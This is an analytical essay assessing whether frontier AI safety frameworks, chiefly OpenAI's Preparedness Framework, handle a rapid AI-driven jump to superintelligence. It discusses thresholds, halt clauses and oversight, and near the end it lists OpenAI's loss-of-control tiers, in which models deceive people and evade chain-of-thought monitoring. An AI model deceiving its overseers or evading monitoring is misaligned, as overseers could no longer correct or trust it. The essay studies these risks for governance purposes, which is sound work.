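# Do frontier AI developers' safety frameworks cover a fast transition from AGI to superintelligence?

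## What would count as recognising a fast transition?

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's policy on which abilities would make its AI models dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The dangers these frameworks most often cover include biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. If AI becomes as good as people at building AI, the research could speed up so much that systems far beyond human ability follow within months, before the developer or any government has learned to handle them. A fast transition is a move from human-level AI to superintelligence in months or less.

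A developer can mention a fast transition in its framework and still have no plan for one, so finding the relevant terms in the document is weak evidence that the framework covers it.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human. Definitions vary, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues of Google DeepMind set a lower bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), that of matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will still be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

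Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. This is close to the philosopher Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which covers scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and scientific communities because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their ASI reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it does the work perhaps ten times faster.

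These choices of definition affect what counts as a fast transition. The gap is much larger if AGI means matching the median person and superintelligence means outperforming a whole research field than if AGI means matching a skilled researcher and superintelligence means being much smarter than the best one. Two people who define the terms differently could therefore watch the same events and disagree about whether AGI and superintelligence arrived together.

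AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce better AI, comes in degrees. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a company has automated most of it. The company passes if its productivity would fall more from no longer using AI agents in its software research than from keeping the agents and laying off half its engineers and researchers. Counting lines of code gives a different answer. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, but in August 2026 it put the share of R&D work that AI completes under only high-level human supervision at 26% (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

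Automation may start a loop of recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Ord includes both systems that improve their own files and systems that build entirely new ones. Recursive self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. A company can automate much of its research without reaching that point if people still choose the questions and approve each training run.

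Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This describes only a pace, whereas a fast transition must also start at AGI and end at superintelligence, so an explosion could stop short of one. In a note, they concede that defining the explosion precisely enough to measure is tricky and leave it to future work. The vocabulary has also shifted, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reserved "fast" for a takeoff of minutes to days and called one of months or years "moderate".

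Clymer and colleagues come closer to a measurable threshold. They consider the point at which AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. The agents would also have to use less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. But agents may reach that level well before superintelligence, and the paper presents its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

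### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good sketched a mechanism for this in 1959 and published the version people now quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

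Good meant this hopefully. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought Good had not addressed the worst consequences. Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

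Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human. Bostrom moved the starting point earlier, to human-level AI. He argued that AIs at that level would help build better AIs, which would help build better ones still. AIs could also copy skills from one another without repeating the training, and investment would surge as the payoff grew. He therefore predicted that superintelligence would be feasible not long after human-level AI.

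Bostrom did not put a number on "not long". The only rate he used was that of processor speed, which then doubled about every eighteen months. At that rate, three doublings would take four and a half years and make a human-like mind run eight times faster, which would be slow by the standard of a fast transition. The present worry is mostly about software, because a developer can use an improved model for further research almost at once.

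Neither man's argument helps much in predicting when a fast transition would happen. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. Bostrom set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, but added in 2008 that he gave it less than a 50% chance by then. A missed date doesn't refute the loop, but it is a reason to judge a framework by how well it would work if the loop started, whatever year its developer expects that to happen.

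### How a safety framework works

Take an invented company, Larkfield, with an invented model, Heron.

Larkfield begins by writing down a threat model, a plausible path from something Heron can do to serious harm. Here, Heron does the work of AI researchers, and Larkfield's models then improve faster than its staff can test them.

Next the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add new safeguards. Larkfield collects fifty research tasks, each of which takes a skilled engineer a week, and sets its threshold at thirty solved without help. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, risk tiers should be measurable, and the model should not yet have reached at least one of them. Without such a tier, the thresholds would give no warning of further advances.

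Larkfield then tests Heron, which solves nineteen tasks on the first attempt, well below the threshold. When engineers give it better tools and more time, it solves thirty-three. This second effort is called elicitation, and without it a developer can conclude that a model is weak when the test was poor. Timing also matters, because a company that tests a model only before public release may already have been using it internally for months.

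Now that Heron has crossed the threshold, Larkfield must tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It must also limit what Heron may do and who may use it. If those safeguards aren't ready, Larkfield must halt release or development. METR found conditions for halting release in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Halting release alone does very little about a fast transition, because Heron can speed up AI research within Larkfield without being released to customers. Preventing that requires a halt to development, or at least to internal deployment, the company's own use of the model.

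Finally, Larkfield publishes its framework and what it found. California's Senate Bill 53 makes this partly a legal duty by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Developers revise these frameworks, so a claim about what a developer has promised needs a version number. According to the index in METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and version 3.3 by May, with 3.4 after that.

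### Why speed is a problem of its own

Suppose Larkfield trains a new model every twelve months and needs nine months to build the safeguards that each new level of ability requires, which leaves three months to spare. Now Heron takes over most of the research, and the gap between models falls to three months. The safeguards for Heron's successor are ready six months after the successor is, just as Larkfield finishes the third model after Heron. The schedule fails because development has sped up, even if nobody at Larkfield has become careless and none of the models are malicious. Only a rule that makes Larkfield wait would change the outcome, and it would have to wait when its rivals might be moving fastest.

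Clymer and colleagues call this adaptation lag, and the real lead times look longer than Larkfield's. They estimate that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. Ord expects that faster progress could outrun technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that the world would have to settle large questions much faster than its institutions can manage, with no time for slow trial and error.

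A decent reply is that AI could speed up the defence as well as the danger. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, accept this for largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where attack and repair could both move at the speed of AI. They also allow that AI may become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would leave more time. But they don't think the reply holds in every field. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus then spreads by itself, while people must manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. Laws and physical security also take time to put in place. So the reply is strongest for software safeguards, and a developer whose framework relies on slower ones needs to start on them early.

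Outsiders may also learn of a jump only after it has happened. In April 2025 Clymer and colleagues wrote that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track systems used inside a company. Some seventeen months later, Chan and colleagues raised much the same problem, finding that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for AI research or don't specify which indicators a company must report. Clymer and colleagues think growing automation is less of a problem for developers, who are unlikely to be caught off guard because they can monitor their own productivity. The developer therefore holds nearly all the evidence about whether its own warning threshold has been reached.

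### Five tests

Outsiders have already assessed these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) evaluated those that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where developers had signed safety commitments. METR's survey records which common elements each framework contains. For the danger of a fast transition alone, five questions address most of what an assessment needs to cover.

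1. Is the risk named? The framework has to identify AI-driven acceleration of AI development as a danger. A general reference to misuse or loss of control is too loose, because a developer could deal with either and never consider speed.

2. Is there a threshold that can be measured? Two people with the same test results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. Developers have an argument for looser wording: Microsoft, for one, defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science is young. That is reasonable where experts can take weeks over a borderline case. It is harder to accept for a danger that consists of having too few weeks.

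3. Is a response specified? The document should commit the company to particular safeguards or to a halt, and the commitment has to reach models that the company uses only internally.

4. Can the response come in time? The warning must precede the danger by longer than the safeguards take to build. Reading the framework can't settle this, since the answer also depends on how quickly AI would improve, which is uncertain.

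5. Can anyone outside check it? Someone whom the developer doesn't control needs enough access to see whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the promised response happened.

A framework can name the risk well and fail on everything else. Suppose Larkfield had written only this: "Advanced AI may greatly accelerate AI research, with serious consequences for society. We will monitor this closely and take appropriate steps." This passage describes the danger fairly, but it sets no threshold against which to judge Heron's result of thirty-three tasks out of fifty. "Appropriate steps" could mean anything from a memo to a complete halt, so nobody can work out whether the response would come soon enough. Larkfield would also do the monitoring internally, with no obligation to tell anyone what it finds.

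In a version with some commitments, Larkfield would run the fifty tasks every month, including on internal models. When a model solved twenty, Larkfield would start building the safeguards for the next level. When a model solved thirty, Larkfield would stop using it for research until an outside auditor confirmed that those safeguards worked. Thirty may be too high, or Heron's successors might get from twenty to thirty in six weeks when the safeguards take nine months to build. An auditor who saw the monthly scores could spot either mistake and tell Larkfield to change the threshold.

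## How fast could the step from AGI to superintelligence be?

Once AI does AI research, two opposing effects influence how fast it improves. A better model is a better researcher, so it should find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Each generation of AI arrives faster than the last if the first effect is stronger, but progress slows down if the second is, even with AI doing all the work.

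### The feedback model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from Forethought, ask what would happen if AI could handle the whole of AI software research. A simple version of their model has one equation:

A = C^r

A is the quality of the software, roughly how much ability a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips. C is the total research effort so far. The exponent r is the return to research, the number of times quality doubles when cumulative effort doubles. For example, doubling the effort quadruples the quality if r is 2, while effort has to quadruple to double the quality if r is 0.5.

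The loop comes from a second assumption, that the effort going in each month grows in proportion to A. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it, but the AI supplies that effort twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Here is how that works out if the first doubling takes 12 months:

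| r | First doubling | Second | Third | First five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 31 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. When r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. This is impossible in practice because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip, so the model can only describe progress before that limit.

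An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast transition either. With r at 2, five doublings take nearly three years if the first takes twelve months. If automation cut the first doubling to two months, all five would take less than six months. The follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), therefore also models the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. Nobody knows how many doublings lie between AGI and superintelligence.

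*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Factories take time to build, so a transition within months would have to come mostly from software.

### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. By one standard estimate, it triples every year. Research effort, measured by staff numbers and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, which is the dividing line.

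That figure is very sensitive to the inputs. The estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 2.5-fold a year for the first, largest stage of training at frontier scale and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort still triples each year, r is 0.8 with the first estimate and 2.1 with the second. Effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calculation because they don't know how much of total spending goes to running these agents.

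Forethought is more confident that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so neither paper is independent confirmation of the other. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort, which gives some reason for doubt. The comparison is limited, though, because none of those industries made a product that could do the research itself.

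### Reasons for a slower path

AI systems that do AI research need chips for their experiments as well as for running themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its R&D computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and the same number of chips, many of them might spend their time waiting for chips. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem, and also that training a new model from scratch takes months. They respond that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so the same chips could support more experiments and shorter runs.

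This answer works best if new algorithms help equally at every scale, and there is evidence that they don't. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that gains from algorithmic progress had been about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If the best ideas only help in huge runs, automated researchers would need more chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which ability stops improving until the supply of chips catches up. They rightly caution against taking this case literally, because developers have had more chips every year, so they have looked for methods that suit more chips and had little reason to look for others.

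Diminishing returns could also set in because AI helps with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process then needs a thousand times less computing power, the total only falls from 100 units to about 50, so efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the computing power needed to run models, and smaller ones in the search for new model designs.

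Adding more agents may not solve this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reviewed experiments with agents working in parallel and found that they get through many problems faster but improve much less at solving harder ones. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like. His point matters most if AI progress depends on a few difficult ideas. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, a large number of mediocre researchers might be what a company needs.

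Some tasks also need real-world time. AI can produce its own practice problems in mathematics and coding and check the answers, but a lot of other work has no automatic checker. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, people who believe the transition will take less than a year expect automated researchers to discover a way of learning as efficient as a person's, after which AI would need very little human data. That might happen, but nobody has made this breakthrough yet. A "narrow" acceleration, in easily checked fields such as software and mathematics, would fall short of superintelligence, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

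People also have to review the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that its model, Claude, writes so much of the code. Under Amdahl's law, if review takes a fifth of a project's time, doing everything else instantly would make the project at most five times faster. Unlike the other limits, a company can remove this one whenever it likes by letting AI review AI, and it would be most tempted to do so when human review was slowing it down the most.

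### The developers' own measurements

In 2026 the developers started publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures who does the work, not how quickly the research advances. If people still do the slowest three quarters, the overall pace may hardly change. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, adds that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of R&D tasks but completing none entirely on its own.

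OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures volume, and a day of an agent's work could be worth much more or much less than a day of a person's.

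Naam's reading of OpenAI's data suggests much less capable models. On research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. He puts their 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July was no better than the average. The equivalent figure for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on METR's coding tasks was three hours, though Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's claim and his can both be true, because an agent that needs correcting twice during a three-day job has failed to work alone but may still have saved a researcher most of three days. But a loop with no humans in it needs agents that can work alone, and on this evidence such agents were a long way off.

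### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that it isn't self-sustaining yet, but they estimate that it is much closer.

Forethought's model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software quality does. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this is true of existing AI models. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For research effort to double over the same 4.5 points, each point has to make research roughly 15% more productive. If r is 1, that is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue without more staff or chips.

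One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those numbers, the same calculation puts the loop at 3.5 to 7 times too weak to sustain itself, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore depends on how far one trusts Anthropic's engineers to judge their own productivity. An average over two years also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that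 each additional point is now worth more than before. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to its researchers and to data on unreleased models. They used the company's own version of the ECI to compare how quickly its models had improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

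Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a wider range than this interval. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

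METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% came from using AI, but considers that number very uncertain. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who have pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR and the critics could both be right, since a company also uses compute to do experiments and run agents. If so, AI did speed up the research, but Anthropic had to spend more and more to get that speedup. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without the extra spending, and METR's result can't show whether Anthropic's research would do so.

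Anthropic's measured pace had only doubled, but in informal polls, employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points would have reached the threshold. The internal model is newer and probably scores higher, so the required gain is probably larger. METR also considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a company doesn't become 12 times faster because its engineers write code 12 times faster.

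Anyone who follows only released models would see less of this acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, and then at 1.7, in its own documents. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace, but METR judged that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

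METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, and its view changed several times during the assessment. Readers can't easily check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Where forecasters disagree

Forecasts have shifted quickly. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) whether growth in effective compute, a measure that combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. By May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The September paper by Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,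 and others cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

METR's report moved some people further towards expecting a fast transition. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. But Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their case alongside the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's case for faster progress. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

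These people are not all predicting the same event. Even if Clark is right that AI will build its own successor by 2028, there would be no fast transition if r turned out to be 0.6. AI would build that successor without human help, but the next one would take longer.

The most useful evidence would be how much algorithmic efficiency grows now that agents are adding so much research effort. Suppose a company's total research effort, including its agents' work, grows sixfold in a year. If efficiency still only triples, r is about 0.6 and Naam is right about diminishing returns. If efficiency grows tenfold, r is about 1.3 and Forethought's loop looks realistic. One year's figures could mislead, since the formula assumes steady growth and effort has recently jumped, but two or three years of such figures would be strong evidence. To help resolve the dispute over chips, Cunningham and colleagues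 suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A simpler version would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. Naam's other argument is easier to test, because it would fail if OpenAI's models began to complete week-long research tasks reliably on their own.

Cunningham and colleagues could find no public figures on how much any developer spends on running AI for research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. His worry about publishing the methods is reasonable, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the annual growth rates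 of research effort and efficiency, which would be enough for a rough estimate of r.

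## What does OpenAI's framework say about self-improvement?

AI self-improvement is one of the three areas of capability that OpenAI tracks most closely, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by 4 December, so this section assesses version 2. OpenAI used that version in September to assess its flagship model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

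Before version 2, self-improvement was part of a broader category, Model Autonomy, which also covered models that copy themselves and resist shutdown or act for long periods without direction. OpenAI made it a separate category because it saw a distinct risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe risk is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

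OpenAI worries that new abilities and dangers could emerge too quickly for its existing oversight to identify and deal with, and that people could lose control of the AI as a result. This is the adaptation lag that Clymer and colleagues describe, so the framework clearly passes the first of the five tests, which requires it to name the risk.

### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI sets two thresholds for self-improvement. One of them, Critical, is the ability to improve recursively, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough to meet this threshold. The leading indicator shows that a change is coming, and the lagging indicator shows it only after it has happened.

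| Threshold | What the model does | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Meet its High standard of security |
| Critical (leading indicator) | Works as a superhuman research scientist | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
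| Critical (lagging indicator) | Causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months | The same |

The lagging indicator is the most precise part. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace has to last "several months", so a single four-week generation wouldn't count. If that means three months, OpenAI would be about three generations further on by the time it met the indicator, which is why critics say this warning comes late.

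A company could speed up a lot without reaching this level. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, a 20-week generation would still take ten and a half weeks. At 3 times the old pace, the top of METR's wider range, it would take nearly seven weeks. The comparison is rough because METR's baseline is later than 2024 and its estimate is for Anthropic, not OpenAI.

People could still disagree about whether OpenAI had met the lagging indicator. The framework defines a generation only by the example of o1 and o3, though OpenAI could have specified a gain in points on a capability index. The model must also have caused the faster progress. If OpenAI doubled its stock of chips in the same months, someone would have to work out how much of the speed-up came from the chips. METR could only guess at the equivalent split for Anthropic.

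The leading indicator has no numerical threshold. "Superhuman" could mean better than the average OpenAI researcher or better than the best one. It's also unclear how to classify a model that writes and debugs experiments faster than anyone but has poor judgement about which ones to run.

Still, it makes sense to have both indicators, because either could apply without the other. If diminishing returns are strong, AI could take over all the research without making it five times faster, so only the leading indicator would apply. A company might also reach a fivefold speed-up while its researchers still choose the questions, in which case only the lagging indicator would apply.

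The High threshold is even harder to apply. A good assistant might double the output of a researcher who was short of help, but add only a tenth to the output of one who was short of chips. OpenAI also has to compare the model's effect with an estimate of how much its 2024 staff would have gained from an extra engineer each, which nobody can observe. A threshold based on a measurable result, such as researchers finishing comparable projects 50% faster, would be easier to apply.

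OpenAI partly makes up for this vagueness by choosing automated tests and setting an "indicative" score for each in advance. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that keep up. Automating them is sensible, since a two-month assessment is of little use if a new generation of models takes one month. But the indicative scores aren't decisive, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The lagging indicator nearly passes the second test, which requires a measurable threshold, but High and the leading indicator fail it.

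### What OpenAI must do at each level

At the High capability level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and tampering. Its security standard includes encryption, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and regular audits by outside firms. These measures are worth having because a thief could use the model's weights to start the same acceleration elsewhere, but they do nothing to slow the acceleration inside OpenAI, where the model would be helping with the research.

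OpenAI says that by High it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. Of these three, only security is on its list of requirements for High, so OpenAI could meet every requirement while its safety research was years behind.

Cyber is the only category in which High also specifically requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, points out how much therefore depends on the cyber threshold. The lack of such a requirement for self-improvement at High matters because a model that does AI research has an unusual opportunity to influence its successors.

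OpenAI partly addresses this elsewhere in the framework by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model that reaches High or Critical in any category. The commentary welcomes the new attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but criticizes OpenAI for generally not specifying how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

The requirement at Critical is much stronger, because OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had specified none. Its examples of safeguards were all for High, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Under version 2 as written, OpenAI would have to halt development if it built an AI that was a superhuman research scientist.

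It is less clear how long OpenAI would have to stop. The halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which could take a week. A separate rule requires a Critical model to have safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it is still in development. Together, these rules are a real restriction, but OpenAI would be writing its own standard when it had the most to gain from an easy one.

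The halt clause also doesn't specify what OpenAI must stop. "Further development" could mean training the Critical model or training any model at the company. If OpenAI stopped training a Critical model but let it design the next one, development would have halted in the narrow sense, but the self-improvement loop would continue. OpenAI probably intends something broader, because the heading of its section on Critical models includes internal use as well as development. A revised clause should make the broader scope explicit.

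OpenAI's framework covers agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially extend what its AI can do. OpenAI will test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. It also promises to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

The third test is whether the framework specifies a response. OpenAI's does this well at Critical and poorly at High. However, OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The same halt clause also applies to cyber. GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical there, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

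### Who decides

OpenAI tests the model and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. It also reviews a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could happen, what OpenAI has done to prevent it and how much risk remains. It then recommends whether to go ahead.

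The group can't block decisions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without involving the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary.

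A halt would therefore require the chief executive to agree or the board to intervene. The board might be slow to notice a problem. If OpenAI produced a new generation every four weeks, a committee that met quarterly would see only about every third one before the company moved on. Version 2's fast track for urgent cases speeds up the advisory group's review but leaves the final decision with the leadership. Employees may be a better safeguard, because any of them can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

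The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The formal powers are the same either way, but the advisory group relies on other people's evaluations, and its recommendations will get worse if those evaluations do.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

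OpenAI published a second framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how the company manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Self-improvement isn't a category of its own. OpenAI mentions it as one possible source of loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It divides this risk into three tiers:

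- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to.
- Tier 2: it is broadly equal to an expert on complex, sustained tasks, and it can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.
- Tier 3: it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control.

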